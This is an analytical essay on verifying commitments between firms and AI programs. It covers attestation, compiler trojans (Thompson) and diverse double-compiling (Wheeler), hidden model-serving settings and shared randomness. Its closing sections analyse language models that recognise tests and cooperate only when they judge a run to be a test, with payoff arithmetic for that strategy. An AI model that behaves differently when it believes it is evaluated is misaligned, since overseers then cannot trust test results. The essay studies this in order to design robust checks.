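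When the weights are public, as displayed code is in a program game, the reader can check a large model's computation without asking for a proof. In Merbaum and colleagues' system, a server multiplies the model's large matrices, and the reader's computer does the remaining, lighter steps and checks each product at a few random positions. An error-correcting code spreads any wrong entry over many positions, so the checks are very likely to catch a mistake. A laptop that could not run Llama 4 alone ran it this way at 7 to 15 tokens per second, and the server did almost no extra work.

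### Ruling out an override

Hashes, attestations and proofs provide evidence about a particular text or run. An override is a separate action by the incumbent, so evidence about *Fight* can't rule it out. To prevent overrides, the incumbent has to make the program the only way to set its prices.

If the protected region creates the only password to the incumbent's pricing system, and the attested code contains no instruction to reveal it, the managers can't change prices themselves. But they can still switch the machine off, and if prices then stay high, this has the same effect as choosing to accommodate.

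To close this gap, the incumbent has to lose money if the machine sends no report. It could place a deposit of more than 2 in a smart contract, which returns the money after an entry only if it receives a signed document from the protected region showing that prices have fallen. A manager who switches the machine off then loses the deposit. The entrant must still trust the hardware's maker, the blockchain and whoever set up the pricing system, who might have kept a second password.

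### When the code matches but the behaviour differs

Computers don't run source code directly. Another program, often a compiler, first translates it into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler can insert a fault that no source code reveals:

1. He altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it added a secret password of his own.
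2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have noticed this. He therefore added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated its own source code.
3. He translated the altered source once and then restored the original, clean source.

From then on, the clean source produced a compiler that inserted the secret password and passed the trick on to its successors.

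An incumbent could give the entrant the genuine source code of *Fight* and a compiler that turns it into instructions to accommodate. Trusted hardware measures the compiled program by hashing it, so the entrant has to compile the source itself to know which hash to expect. If it uses the incumbent's compiler, the hashes match and the entrant is deceived. If it uses a different compiler, the hashes will probably differ even if the incumbent is honest, because compilers translate the same source in different ways.

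In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed a way to check whether a suspect compiler matches its source code. The reader compiles that source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the second result should be identical to it.

Programs also depend on settings and inputs outside the displayed file. *Fight* might read the size of the incumbent's cash reserve from another file and accommodate when the reserve is low. Language models have many such settings, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several that customers can't check when they use a secret model over the internet: the numerical precision, hidden instructions that the company adds to the customer's question, and how much reasoning the model may do. According to Solberg, FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut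 short as a valid shorter one, so "fight, unless the entrant is small" could arrive as "fight".

The random number is another outside input. The milder punishment clause described earlier fights just over half the time. If the incumbent supplies the random number, it can choose one that makes the program accommodate. In Sable, the customer supplies the number, which prevents this, but an entrant who could run the program in advance might then pick a number that avoids a price war. The jointly controlled lottery of Kalai and colleagues solves the problem if each firm publishes a hash of its number before either reveals its number.

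Finally, a program controls only some of its owner's actions. The incumbent's program might cut prices as it should while the managers secretly compensate the entrant or offer to buy it at a good price. The price war would still happen, but the entrant would end up with a payoff well above -1. Checking the code can't reveal such a payment.

### Identifying a model without understanding it

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) described extreme mutual transparency and credible commitment as out of reach for the systems of the time. Attestation and proofs have since made it possible to show which weights produced an answer. This helps with commitment, but a large model has billions of weights, and knowing them all doesn't tell a reader what the model will do against a particular entrant.

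The reader can test the model instead. A hash makes the tests more useful by tying them to the weights that will later make the decision. If the incumbent proves that the same weights ran in the test and in the later decision, it can't pass the test with one model and play with another.

The same model may still behave differently in a test. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* connects this to its result on undetectable deviations. If a reader sees only a program's behavior on certain test inputs, the owner can change its behavior on all other inputs without the reader noticing. Tests can therefore deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real input.

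In a simple program game, the reader can make a trial run identical to the real one. *Look First* gives the incumbent's program exactly the text that it will receive in the real game. If the program reads nothing else, it can't detect that the run is a trial. An AI agent that reads the news, checks the date and exchanges messages with customers receives many clues about whether a run is real, and a reader can't reproduce all of them in advance.

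Language models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models test conversations and real ones and asked which were tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. A model would need this ability to behave differently in tests, but recognising tests when asked doesn't mean that it will.

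In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 could gain from a model that can tell a test from the real game. Suppose player 1's program tests player 2's model and cooperates only if the model cooperates in the test. The model cooperates when it classifies the situation as a test and defects otherwise. It classifies a test correctly with probability d and misclassifies the real game as a test with probability f. By the same arithmetic as for misread code, player 2 gets 3d - f on average. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 2.6, compared with 2 if the model always cooperated.

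Player 1 can test the model several times and cooperate only if it passes every test. If the model detects each test independently, it passes n tests with probability dⁿ, and player 2 gets 3dⁿ - f. This falls to about 2.09 with three tests and 1.87 with four, so player 2 does better by being honest when there are four. But if all the tests share one clue, such as a date in the past, a model that detects the clue passes them all, and player 2 still gets 2.6 however many tests there are.
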